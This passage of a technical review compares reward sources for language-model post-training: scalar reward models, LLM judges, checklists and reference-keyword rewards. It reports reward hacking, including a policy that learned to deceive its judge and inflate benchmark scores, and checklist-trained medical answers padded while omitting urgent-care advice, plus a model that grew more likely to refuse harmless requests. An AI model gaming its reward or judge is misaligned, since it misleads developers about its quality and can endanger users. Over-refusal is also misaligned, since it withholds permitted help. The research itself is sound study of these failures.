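The reward model clearly helped by this measure, and the other benchmarks the team tracked during the stage moved by at most 1.3 points. But GLM-4.5-Air still writes better according to the same judge, and weak pretraining can't explain the difference because both models share the same pretrained base. RLHF closed about two thirds of the gap, and the rest may come from the choice of prompts, the short run, the reward model's preferences or the six stages of reinforcement learning before RLHF. The team's results can't separate these causes because it did not measure creative writing before the end of the search stage or try a reward model tuned for style.

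Harmful content was one of the two reasons for the stage, but the team's benchmarks include no safety test, so the published scores don't show whether the reward model made Rufus-Air safer.

### Apertus in 2025: a reward model for the uncontroversial part

*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the first Apertus models, which Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre built in sizes of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team divided its preference training by whether a good answer depends on people's values. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored answers to 380,537 uncontroversial prompts, such as factual and technical questions. For another 72,698 prompts, Qwen3-32B graded answers against a charter of Swiss values.

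Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they used Skywork because existing reward models favour qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, which few people dispute on most topics, and because it ranked near the top of reward-model benchmarks in summer 2025. They did not trust such models on moral and political questions, where preferences differ between countries. The classifier that separated contested prompts from the rest agreed with human labels 73% of the time, and the volunteers who supplied those labels were unanimous on only 52% of the items, so some contested prompts must have gone to the reward model anyway.

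Apertus avoided the missing-zero problem by converting scores to ranks. The policy first generated ten answers to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. Each later answer's reward was the fraction of those ten scores that it matched or beat, so an answer that matched or beat nine received 0.9.

The training method, quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO), turns each rank q into a target probability for the answer:

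target = starting probability × exp(q/β) / Z, where Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The constant β controls how far the policy may move, and Z keeps the average multiplier at 1. If β is 1, the training target is to make an answer with a rank of 0.9 about 1.43 times as likely as before, and one with a rank of 0.1 about 0.64 times as likely. Apertus used an effective β of about 0.03 on average, which is much more selective. The target multiplier is then about 33 for an answer that beats all ten references, 1.2 for one that beats nine and 0.04 for one that beats eight. Training may move the policy only part of the way to these targets, but they show how heavily the method relies on the reward model's ordering of the best few answers, where the model has the least information.

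The team also used the reward model to choose which answers to train on. Each prompt had 21 candidates, ten from the policy and eleven from larger or more polished models. The team took one answer that scored higher than all of the policy's own and one that scored lower than most of them. This meant scoring about eight million answers, which suits a small model that needs only one pass through each.

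### Apertus 1.5: a judge that writes one digit

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which uses DPO for preference training and no scalar reward model. The 70-billion-parameter version first trains offline, on a fixed set of answer pairs. Both sizes then train online, where the policy generates new answers to each prompt and a judge picks the best and worst.

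For the offline pairs, 24 language models with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters answered about 260,000 prompts. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large general model from Alibaba, graded every answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. It graded each aspect separately, using a written description of every grade. For helpfulness, a 3 means the answer is accurate and useful, while a 5 also requires depth.

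The judge writes only one token and gives no reasons. Software restricts its choice to the digits 1 to 5, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and averages the digits, weighted by those probabilities. The weighted average can separate answers that would tie if the team used only the most likely digit. Lee and colleagues had scored answers this way in 2023, and the first Apertus did so on a scale from 1 to 9 for its controversial prompts. An answer's final score is the average of its four aspect scores.

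This works much more like a scalar reward model than like NVIDIA's generative judge, because a network reads a prompt and an answer once and produces a number without an explanation. But the standard is now a written rubric, which the team can edit. Each grade also has a described meaning, so a 4 on one prompt is roughly comparable with a 4 on another. The drawback is the amount of computation, since grading 6.2 million answers on four aspects required about 25 million readings by a model with 235 billion parameters.

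### Four aspects, or one?

The four grades were closely correlated. Across all the answers, the correlations between aspects ranged from 0.838 to 0.916 (1 would mean that one grade perfectly predicts another). Xu and colleagues conclude that the average is close to a single measure of quality, which seems similar to what a scalar reward model learns without a rubric.

Part of the agreement comes from the mix of models. A very small model often gives answers that are false, unhelpful and off the point at once, which raises every correlation. The team therefore ran a second check on another dataset with 60,829 prompts and 30 models. They subtracted the prompt's average and the model's average from each grade, then added back the overall average. Suppose an answer scores 4.0 for helpfulness, and the average is 3.5 for its prompt, 4.2 for its model and 3.4 overall. The adjusted score is 4.0 −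 3.5 − 4.2 + 3.4 = −0.3, slightly worse than expected from that model on that prompt.

This adjustment lowered the correlations on the second dataset from 0.749–0.849 to 0.641–0.748. Xu and colleagues consider this high enough to make a single aspect "a safe simplification", and they used only helpfulness for online training. That claim is a little strong, since a correlation of 0.7 means that one aspect accounts for about half of the variation in another. They tested each aspect on three benchmarks of judging accuracy and found similar averages, but they did not report the average of all four aspects as a baseline. On the part of RM-Bench designed to catch judges that favor style over substance, the large judge was right 67.9% of the time when grading helpfulness and 80.4% when grading truthfulness.

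Changing the judge seems to have fixed most of that weakness. For online training, the team used Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and much smaller model whose helpfulness grades were right 80.9% of the time on the same test. It matched or beat the larger judge's average on all three benchmarks. It also fits on one server, while the larger judge needs four, which matters during online training because the policy has to wait for the judge's scores. Even so, the run for the smaller Apertus used 8 of its 24 servers for judging.

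For the offline pairs, the team always paired the highest-scoring of the 24 answers with the lowest-scoring. The worst answers were easy to identify, since 96.7% of the rejected answers scored below 2. At the top, 86.5% of the chosen answers scored 4.9 or more, so tiny differences in the judge's probabilities often decided the winner. The judge had also written one of the candidates, and its own answers won 21.6% of the time, while Qwen3.5-397B-A17B won only 16.2% despite a slightly higher average score. Xu and colleagues say they can't rule out self-preference, but the judge's model may instead have been less consistent, producing more of the very best answers and more weak ones. Qwen models as a group supplied about 76% of the chosen answers.

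### Why one team kept the scalar model and the other dropped it

Xu and colleagues justify the new judge's rubric, size and accuracy, but they don't explain why they dropped Skywork. They may have wanted more control over what gets scored. The first Apertus needed a reward model for ordinary quality and a judge for values, while a general judge can do either job with a different prompt. The same Qwen3.6-27B also writes the feedback for the smaller model's charter training. Licensing is another possibility, as it was for LLM-jp. The 2025 project used a reward model and two answer-writing models from the Llama family, while the new pool of 24 models includes none. This evidence is circumstantial, and the project already had strict licensing rules when it used the Llama models.

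Preference training improved Apertus 1.5. The average across the team's development benchmarks rose from 49.3% to 54.8% for the smaller model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the larger one. Their chat scores rose by 8.7 and 25.9 points, respectively. The models also became more cautious and refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones much more often. These results don't show whether the judge did better than Skywork would have, because the team did not run the new recipe with Skywork's scores.

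The closest thing to a comparison comes from the team's search for DPO settings. They took the 8-billion-parameter Apertus checkpoint from 2025, before preference training, and applied offline DPO with many different settings. The best run raised the benchmark average by 5.5 points. The released 2025 model, which was trained on scores from Skywork and the charter judge, averaged 3.1 points above the same starting checkpoint.

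| Test | Before preference training | 2025 model | Best new offline run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 5.1 | 12.9 | 30.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 60.1 | 68.4 | 64.1 |
| Average of 16 benchmarks | 47.8 | 51.0 | 53.4 |

This comparison is biased toward the new approach because 53.4 is the best score from a grid of runs evaluated on the same benchmarks. The training method, prompts and answers changed along with the scorer. The new answers came from a larger and more recent group of models, which alone could account for much of the gain in chat. The older model still follows instructions better.

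Rufus-Air has no such comparison because Amazon did not try a judge in the final stage. Its case for the scalar model is practical, since a small team can download the file, run it with little compute and get a large improvement in chat scores within a few dozen steps, if it finds prompts the model can score. Apertus 1.5 used neither a scalar model nor new human labels, but switching from Skywork to Qwen still left the project relying on an outside developer's checkpoint. To find out which kind of scorer trains a better assistant, researchers would have to change only the scorer and keep the prompts, starting policy and training method fixed.

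## Training experiments that compare reward sources

Several research groups have trained the same policy twice with only the scorer changed, which neither Amazon nor the Apertus team did. Most of these groups' policies have between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and language models grade nearly all the chat answers. Within those limits, the experiments show that exact checks can't replace a learned reward for chat. It is much less clear whether the learned reward should come from a scalar model, a judge or a checklist.

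### What exact checks do for chat

Developers who move from exact checks to a preference reward usually change the prompts at the same time, so it is hard to tell which change caused any improvement. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) changed the two separately. They used PPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base, an Alibaba model with no training as an assistant, on 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many subjects with stored answers, or ordinary chat requests. For prompts with a stored answer, the reward came either from a verifier that compared the policy's final answer with the stored one or from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that the Apertus team used in 2025. The chat requests had no stored answers, so only Skywork could score them.

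Qwen2-72B-Instruct, an older Alibaba model, judged the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. All scores are percentages.

| Training prompts | Reward | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Maths | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Maths | Skywork | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
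| Many subjects | Skywork | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Skywork | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

When training used maths prompts, replacing the verifier with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 4.4 points. With questions from many subjects, the same change raised it by 12.7 points, and chat prompts raised it further. A scalar model can reward a better conversational answer only if the prompt allows one, and two correct solutions to an algebra problem may not differ much. The policy trained on chat did about as well at maths as the one trained on maths, although Skywork was never given the correct answers.

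Maths training alone raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9, probably because a raw pretrained model often fails to give a complete answer. Pyatkin and colleagues saw chat scores fall after training on exact checks, but their model could already chat. Adding more checkable data doesn't seem to help much. General-Reasoner-4B, which other researchers trained on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, scored 30.3.

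The verifier runs gained at least 25 points on AlpacaEval 2 without a reward model, but their gains leveled off well below those from Skywork. Yin and colleagues' conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model is therefore slightly too strong. The experiment also leaves open whether the learned reward has to be a scalar, because no run used a language-model judge as the reward.

The pattern held for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base. Training on chat prompts with Skywork gave scores of 63.6 on AlpacaEval 2 and 85.1 on Arena-Hard, while the better verifier run reached 35.6 and 69.0. Maths scores were again close, at 81.0 and 82.4. Smaller Skywork models with 3 and 4 billion parameters also worked. With these, the 4-billion-parameter policy scored lower on AlpacaEval 2, at about 54, but slightly higher on Arena-Hard.

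The team then had Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, judge three of the smaller policies again. The scores were much lower, but the chat-trained policy still led. On Arena-Hard, it scored 40.5, compared with 32.8 and 32.9 for the two verifier-trained policies, so its lead shrank from about 14 points to just under 8. The size of the advantage evidently depends on the judge. Longer answers and heavier formatting don't explain the advantage, since it remained when the benchmark corrected for both.

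Developers who want both kinds of reward must also decide which to use first. Amazon put its scalar model last when training Rufus-Air. In Yin and colleagues' runs, training with a maths verifier and then Skywork gave 83.2 on MATH500, and the reverse order gave 80.4. Arena-Hard scores were nearly the same (80.3 and 80.2), and AlpacaEval 2 scores were slightly higher with Skywork first. These results somewhat support Amazon's order for maths, but not for chat.

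### Reasoning before the answer

A policy can also learn to reason before it replies to a chat request, as models trained on mathematics do. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025) call their version reinforcement learning with model-rewarded thinking (RLMT). The policy writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and a scalar reward model from the first Skywork series scores only the answer. Training still reinforces reasoning that leads to a higher-scoring answer.

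The 40 training runs used versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, about 7,500 real user requests, and DPO, PPO or GRPO. Each policy that reasoned before answering was paired with one that answered directly. In most runs, both policies had first learned to imitate answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without a reasoning trace. The table gives the average score on three chat benchmarks for the GRPO runs with this warm-up.

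| Starting model | Direct answers, before RL | Direct answers, after RL | With reasoning, before RL | With reasoning, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1 | 32.1 | 11.5 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 31.0 | 18.8 | 34.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.5 | 35.8 | 19.4 | 44.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.1 | 31.8 | 21.1 | 39.2 |

In Bhaskar and colleagues' experiments, the scalar reward added 15 to 25 points with or without reasoning. The benefit of reasoning, which they emphasise, was smaller, at 3 to 8 points after reinforcement learning. For the two pretrained models, reasoning already had an advantage after the warm-up, and reinforcement learning slightly narrowed it. The advantage widened only for the two Instruct models, which their developers had already trained as assistants.

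The effect on creative writing was less consistent. Reasoning raised the scores of three of the four models but lowered the pretrained Llama's from 84.2 to 80.9.

RLMT weakens the argument that scalar rewards are no longer useful for training reasoning models, since it shows that a policy can learn to reason from a reward model that doesn't reason itself. It doesn't show whether a different reward would have worked better, because both models in each matched pair were trained with the same reward.

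### Judges with and without reasoning

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, varied the judge instead. The researchers used scores from gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that LLM-jp used as its judge, as the gold standard in place of human preferences. They trained smaller judges to reproduce those scores, then trained policies against the smaller judges. This let them measure reward hacking directly. If a policy's scores from the small judge rise while its gold-standard scores fall, the policy is exploiting the small judge.

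gpt-oss-120b scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, after long reasoning. Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to output the score at once, without reasoning. Other Qwen3 judges, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, first imitated gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores. They then trained with GRPO on the reward

R = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81,

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the judge's. If gpt-oss-120b gave an answer 7 and the judge gave it 4, the reward would be 1 − 9/81, or about 0.89. An invalid score earned −1. This last stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format.

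The team trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, they scored the policies' answers to 1,000 test prompts with both the training judge and gpt-oss-120b.

Most policies trained against judges without reasoning eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell, and every policy showed severe reward hacking by the end. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the fall, but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

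In training against the judges with reasoning, the gold-standard scores kept improving, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The difference would have been hard to predict from the judges' accuracy. In the table, agreement with gpt-oss-120b is scaled so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' gold-standard scores |
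|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, trained by GRPO alone | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 85.94 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, imitation then GRPO | 89.34 | High |

The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less than the 14-billion-parameter judge did, but only the policies trained with the larger judge failed the gold-standard test. Rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b improved the larger judge's agreement but didn't prevent the hacking. Policies also hacked the judges that reasoned but had never imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) likewise reports that a judge's accuracy on maths answers poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it.

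The researchers read over 100 outputs from the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge and found that it had learned to get high scores by consistently deceiving judges instead of writing good answers. Changing gpt-oss-120b's instructions did not stop this. The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, which judges Arena-Hard v2. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing there, above Google's much stronger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

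Policies in the study exploited both kinds of judge, so it does not show that reasoning judges prevent reward hacking. Evaluation with gpt-oss-120b revealed the failure in one case but missed it in the other. The missed failure is more dangerous for a developer who checks progress with a second language model. A high Arena-Hard score is also weak evidence of good writing unless somebody has read the answers.

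The study provides only limited evidence about scalar reward models. Its judges without reasoning read an answer once and give it a number, much as a scalar model does, so it would be surprising if scalar models were immune to the same problem. But these judges learned absolute scores from gpt-oss-120b, whereas Bradley–Terry models learn from people's choices between pairs. The judges also chose among ten digits, while a scalar output layer can produce any number. Once a policy earns a 9 for nearly every answer, such a judge can no longer distinguish between those answers. A Bradley–Terry model has no maximum score, and might fail sooner, later or in a different way.

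Training length may also matter. Yin and colleagues trained for 60 iterations and Amazon for about 29, so their policies had much less time to exploit flaws in the reward model.

### Bradley–Terry models against judges

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) compared Bradley–Terry reward models with judges. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant. It trained on 3,000 maths problems whose answers a simple program can't check, and the reward models had no reference answers. Before this training, the policy averaged 35.20 on five maths competitions.

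Training with three scalar reward models of 7 or 8 billion parameters brought the policy's score to 29.75, 35.96 and 36.12. The best model raised the score by less than a point, and the worst lowered it. Training with Qwen3-32B, prompted to reason as a judge, brought the score to 41.88. A version of that judge further trained on the policy's own answers brought it to 43.41.

The best judge was four times the size of the scalar models, but size doesn't explain the whole difference. Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers reached 38.84, higher than every scalar model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a judge reached 35.67, about the same as the Skywork model of the same size and family. A judge apparently helps when its underlying model is good at the task and can reason through the answer.

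The result seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues', because both teams used the same Skywork checkpoint but only one saw large maths gains. The most likely explanation is that they started from different models. A raw pretrained model has abilities that almost any sensible reward can bring out. Qwen3-1.7B had already been through reinforcement learning, so further progress required scoring correct solutions above plausible but wrong ones, and a scalar model has to assign those scores without working through the problem.

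The team also trained policies on 1,000 real user requests, and those trained with the 32-billion-parameter judge had higher chat win rates than those trained with Skywork. This comparison is the most relevant to open-ended answers, but it is less convincing than the maths result. The judge was four times larger than Skywork, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did the marking, so the win rates may partly reflect biases that the language models share.

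### Turning a reference answer into checks

In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do without a judge during training rather than improve it. Their method, RLVRR, starts with good reference answers to each prompt. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, prepares the checks in advance. It lists the key points an answer should cover, picks short keywords for each from the references, and writes small programs that check style, such as length and formatting.

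During training, a program finds the keywords in the policy's answer and compares their order with the reference:

score for a key point = length of the longest sequence of keywords in the same order / length of the longer keyword list.

Suppose the reference answer on treating a burn mentions "cool water", "20 minutes" and "cling film", in that order. An answer that mentions cling film first and then the other two has two keywords in the right order, so it scores 2/3. An answer that uses every keyword five times has 15 mentions, which lowers its score to 3/15. The content reward is the average over all key points, and the final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

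The order and the penalty for repetition matter a lot. When the team rewarded only the share of keywords that appeared, the policy wrote very long answers to include them all, and its average fell from 31.1 to 17.8. Even the full method checks words rather than meaning, so an answer that warns against cool water still matches the keyword.

The team compared this reward with several others, using GRPO and 10,000 prompts each time. The scores are averages over five chat and instruction-following benchmarks, for pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The times are for the smaller model.

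| Training | 3B policy | 7B policy | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Imitating reference answers | 26.7 | 36.3 | – |
| Random rewards | 11.0 | 12.6 | 121.56 |
| Word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 | 31.6 | 122.38 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a checklist | 28.3 | 37.2 | 128.92 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 37.3 | 131.62 |
| RLVRR | 31.1 | 39.8 | 122.42 |

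RLVRR beat the scalar reward model, Skywork, by 2.3 and 2.5 points with the two pretrained models. It also won when training started from the finished Qwen assistants, where DPO scored slightly below Skywork. With the pretrained models, IFEval and FollowBench account for about three quarters of RLVRR's lead for the smaller model and four fifths for the larger. These benchmarks test whether answers obey explicit constraints, so checks on length and format naturally help. On the conversation benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, RLVRR led by at most 1.6 points with the pretrained models but by 2.0 to 3.8 points with the assistants. The assistants' results are therefore better evidence that the method also improves conversation.

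RLVRR also used reference answers from GPT-4o-mini, which Skywork did not have, and imitating those answers alone produced most of the improvement. The method therefore partly copies a stronger model's answers while leaving the policy free to choose its own wording. That may be very useful for factual explanations, but a request for a poem or advice may have dozens of good answers that share few keywords with the references.

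### When a higher checklist score means a worse answer

In Jiang and colleagues' table, the checklist judge and the scalar model score almost the same, so the checklist brought no clear benefit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a better result for checklists, a relative gain of up to 28% on a medical benchmark, but the comparison was with simple ratings from a judge, not with a scalar reward model.

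*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how a checklist can fail even if every item on it is sensible. The paper describes training Qwen3-4B on medical questions with a weighted sum of a judge's marks as the reward. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the policy on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage measures how much of a detailed checklist the answer satisfies. Appropriateness measures whether it meets criteria that practising doctors wrote and that training didn't use, such as making clear that the user needs emergency care.

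Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained policy replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case. Two language models that compared medical answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained policy, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. No doctors judged the answers, but the held-out criteria and both blind judges agree, which makes the result hard to dismiss.

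Adding up the marks lets several easy items outweigh a vital one. Suppose a checklist for chest pain has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, and calling an ambulance is the only one that might save the user's life. An answer that tells the user to call an ambulance and meets three other criteria scores 0.4. An answer that omits the ambulance but mentions rest, diet, stress and three other easy items scores 0.6, so training favours it.

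The team's remedy, ProRubric, groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. If the ambulance criterion belonged to a group of four, an answer that left out the ambulance would now lose 0.4. ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. Giving the judge the whole checklist and asking for one overall score worked almost as well (36.7 and 34.9). Both methods still left appropriateness far below the untrained policy's, because the trained policy could still gain reward by adding material.

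Shorter answers alone didn't solve the problem. The training data wasn't the cause, since imitating example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, higher than any of the checklist rewards did.

On a similar measure of appropriateness, training against summed checklists lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The two blind judges also preferred the trained policy's writing almost every time. A story may have no single checklist item that outweighs the rest, so summing the items could do less harm there, though the team considers the improvement unexplained. The experiments didn't test a scalar reward model, so they don't show whether one would have avoided the medical failure. A preference model that favors thorough answers might well have encouraged the same padding.

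In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also stop minor criteria from compensating for a failure on an essential one, and use code to check every criterion they can. On tasks with images, their method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than verifiable rewards alone. Those tasks mostly have definite answers, so the gain may not carry over to chat.

### What each reward costs

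Training with a scalar model takes only a little more computing time than training with an exact check. On the same maths prompts and the same eight-GPU machine, Yin and colleagues' run took 2.6 hours with the verifier and 3.0 with Skywork, an increase of about 15%. Jiang and colleagues measured an 8% increase over random rewards, which require no computation. RLVRR added less than 1%, plus $21.36 for GPT-4o-mini to prepare the checks. The figure for their checklist judge is slightly lower than the scalar model's, but it excludes the judge's own computation, which ran on OpenAI's computers.

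A judge that reasons needs far more compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used four machines with eight GPUs each to train the policy and another four to run the judge, which adds about 3,800 GPU-hours over a full 120-hour run. At its longest setting, the 8-billion-parameter judge wrote an average of 982 tokens of reasoning per answer. Judges that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens used less compute but led to weaker policies or more reward hacking. Comparing every pair of answers, instead of scoring them one by one, made training about six times slower.

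In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how the amount of judging grows with the number of comparisons. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, generated eight answers to each prompt, which form 28 pairs. Judging each pair with a separate call for each of about four criteria takes about 112 calls per prompt. The last column is an average over four chat and writing benchmarks.

| Method of judging | Calls per prompt | Judge tokens in training | Average score |
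|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score per answer | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |
| Every pair, all criteria together | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
| Every pair, one criterion at a time | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |

Comparing answers in pairs used about seven times as many tokens as scoring them one at a time, and raised benchmark scores by roughly 6 points. Judging each criterion separately then nearly quadrupled the token count and added another 0.8 points. Even the 6-point gain is uncertain, because the same Qwen model judged both the training answers and the benchmarks.

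Scalar models persist partly because they need little compute. With one eight-GPU machine, a university group can train a 4-billion-parameter policy against Skywork in a little over three hours, but it can't spare as many machines for the judge as for the policy. Other reward sources can also run on little compute. For a judge that outputs a single digit, like the one for Apertus 1.5, the compute needed depends mostly on the judge's size. RLVRR needs even less and did better than Skywork in its developers' tests, but none of the model developers discussed earlier reports using it.

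A scalar model also takes less preparation, since it needs no reference answer, checklist or instructions for a judge. This probably matters most to small teams. NVIDIA ran a 235-billion-parameter judge 16 times per prompt, so saving compute alone would be a weak reason for a large developer to keep a scalar model.

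## How well reward models match human judgements of chat and writing

Language models graded nearly all the chat answers in the training experiments, so those results are weak evidence of whether reward models agree with people. Researchers test agreement more directly with preference pairs. A person chooses between two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model scores both without access to the choice. The model is correct if it scores the chosen answer higher.

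A model that gave random scores would get half of the pairs right, so chance is 50%. On a test with 1,200 pairs, random scores would usually land between 47% and 53%, so a result of 52% is not evidence of skill. A result of 42% on a large test shows that the model tends to prefer what readers reject. Some tests offer four answers with only one right, so chance on those is 25%.

### Why disagreement among readers limits the score

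If 70% of readers would prefer story A to story B, and the test records the choice of one reader picked at random, a model that always knew the majority's favourite would still be wrong 30% of the time on such pairs. Many tests use three readers and record the majority's choice. That choice matches the preference of readers in general with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 ≈ 0.78,

so the best attainable score rises to about 78%. Dropping the pairs that divide readers raises it further, but the test then leaves out the cases where taste matters most. An accuracy of 70% could therefore be nearly perfect on one test and mediocre on another.

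### Chat answers with a clear fault

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly avoids this limit by testing reward models on answers that are objectively wrong. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. The prompts cover facts, precise instructions, maths, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers. On a question of the last kind, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", a reward model should score red and green about equally, and both well above any wrong answer. In the other five areas, the model has to pick the one right answer out of four.

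The team tested whether models notice off-topic answers by having a language model slightly alter the user's prompt, then collecting answers to the altered version. For example, a request for a birthday poem for a sister might be changed to ask for one for a colleague. The resulting poem could be good but would not answer the original request.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the scalar model that the Apertus team used in 2025, had the highest average, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. The related Skywork model that Amazon used for Rufus-Air averaged 78.4%. Among general models acting as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.5% and Claude Opus 4 averaged 76.5%. A small scalar model can evidently match a much larger judge at catching bad answers, but that is easier than predicting which of two good answers people would prefer.

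Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their reward models on a test of human preferences from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), and most scored about the same. The 14 models that scored between about 50% and 73% on RewardBench 2 all scored between 59.5% and 63.5% on this test, as did one that scored only 42% on RewardBench 2. Readers may disagree so often on the test's pairs of responses that no model could score much higher, or the models may share the same weaknesses.

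### Two tests of writing that seem to disagree

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) collected stories for *LitBench* from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts and vote on them. Their reward models, trained on the votes, matched 78% of the forum's preferences, while the best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, matched 73%. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the opposite for scalar models, which averaged 52.7% on its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. Judges averaged 53.9% and generative reward models supposedly 81.8%.

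| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories by Reddit users | Texts in 51 categories by 20 language models |
| Test pairs | 2,480 | 1,200 English, 600 Chinese |
| Preferred text | More upvotes, despite being posted later | Higher score from trained annotators |
| Length | Preferred story longer in about half of the pairs | English averages: 1,450 words preferred, 840 rejected |
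| Faulty texts | No separate check | Automatic filter removed about 15% of texts |
| Scalar models | Trained on 43,827 pairs from the same forum | Four existing models, used as published |
| Scalar accuracy | 78% (best) | 52.7% (average) |
| Judge accuracy | 73% (best of ten) | 53.9% (average of 14) |
| Generative accuracy | 78% without written reasoning, 72% with it | 81.8% (best of three, English only) |

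The 81.8% figure is for one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, on the English pairs. It scored 73.3% on the Chinese pairs. The other two generative models averaged about 58% across both languages, and all three averaged about 65%. In English, the best scalar model scored 62.6% and the second-best generative model scored 62.5%. The generative models' advantage in this test is real, but it is much smaller than the headline figure implies and depends heavily on one model.

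The scalar average is also questionable. One of the four models, NVIDIA's AceMath-7B, was built to grade maths. Its English results are identical to those of a Skywork model nearly four times its size in seven of the eight genre groups and differ by one point in the other, which looks like a copying error.

Ying and colleagues also emphasise that individual models' scores vary widely between genres. On the Chinese pairs, for example, AceMath-7B scored 18.2% on poetry and 61.5% on role-playing. But nearly all the Chinese poetry scores are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests that this group has only eleven pairs. AceMath-7B's score would then mean it got two of the eleven right, which is weak evidence of how well it judges poetry.

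Most of the apparent conflict over scalar models comes from differences in their training data. Fein and colleagues trained theirs on earlier votes from the same forum. Llama-3.1-8B matched 58.1% of the forum's preferences when prompted as a judge, and a scalar model built on Llama reached 78% after training. Because older stories have had more time to collect votes, the team kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. Accuracy on the same test levelled off at 65% without that rule and at 70% without balancing for length, which also left the model with a strong preference for longer stories.

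The trained model's skill barely carried over to other readers and texts. On five outside tests of writing, many of them built on edited or AI-written drafts, it scored 66.8% on one and between 47% and 54% on the rest. It had apparently learned this forum's tastes. The team read 50 pairs and found that the forum often prefers a twist or surprising humour. Results from both benchmarks therefore suggest that a scalar model needs training on the relevant readers' choices. The Skywork models in the second test were trained on general chat preferences, which helped little with creative writing.

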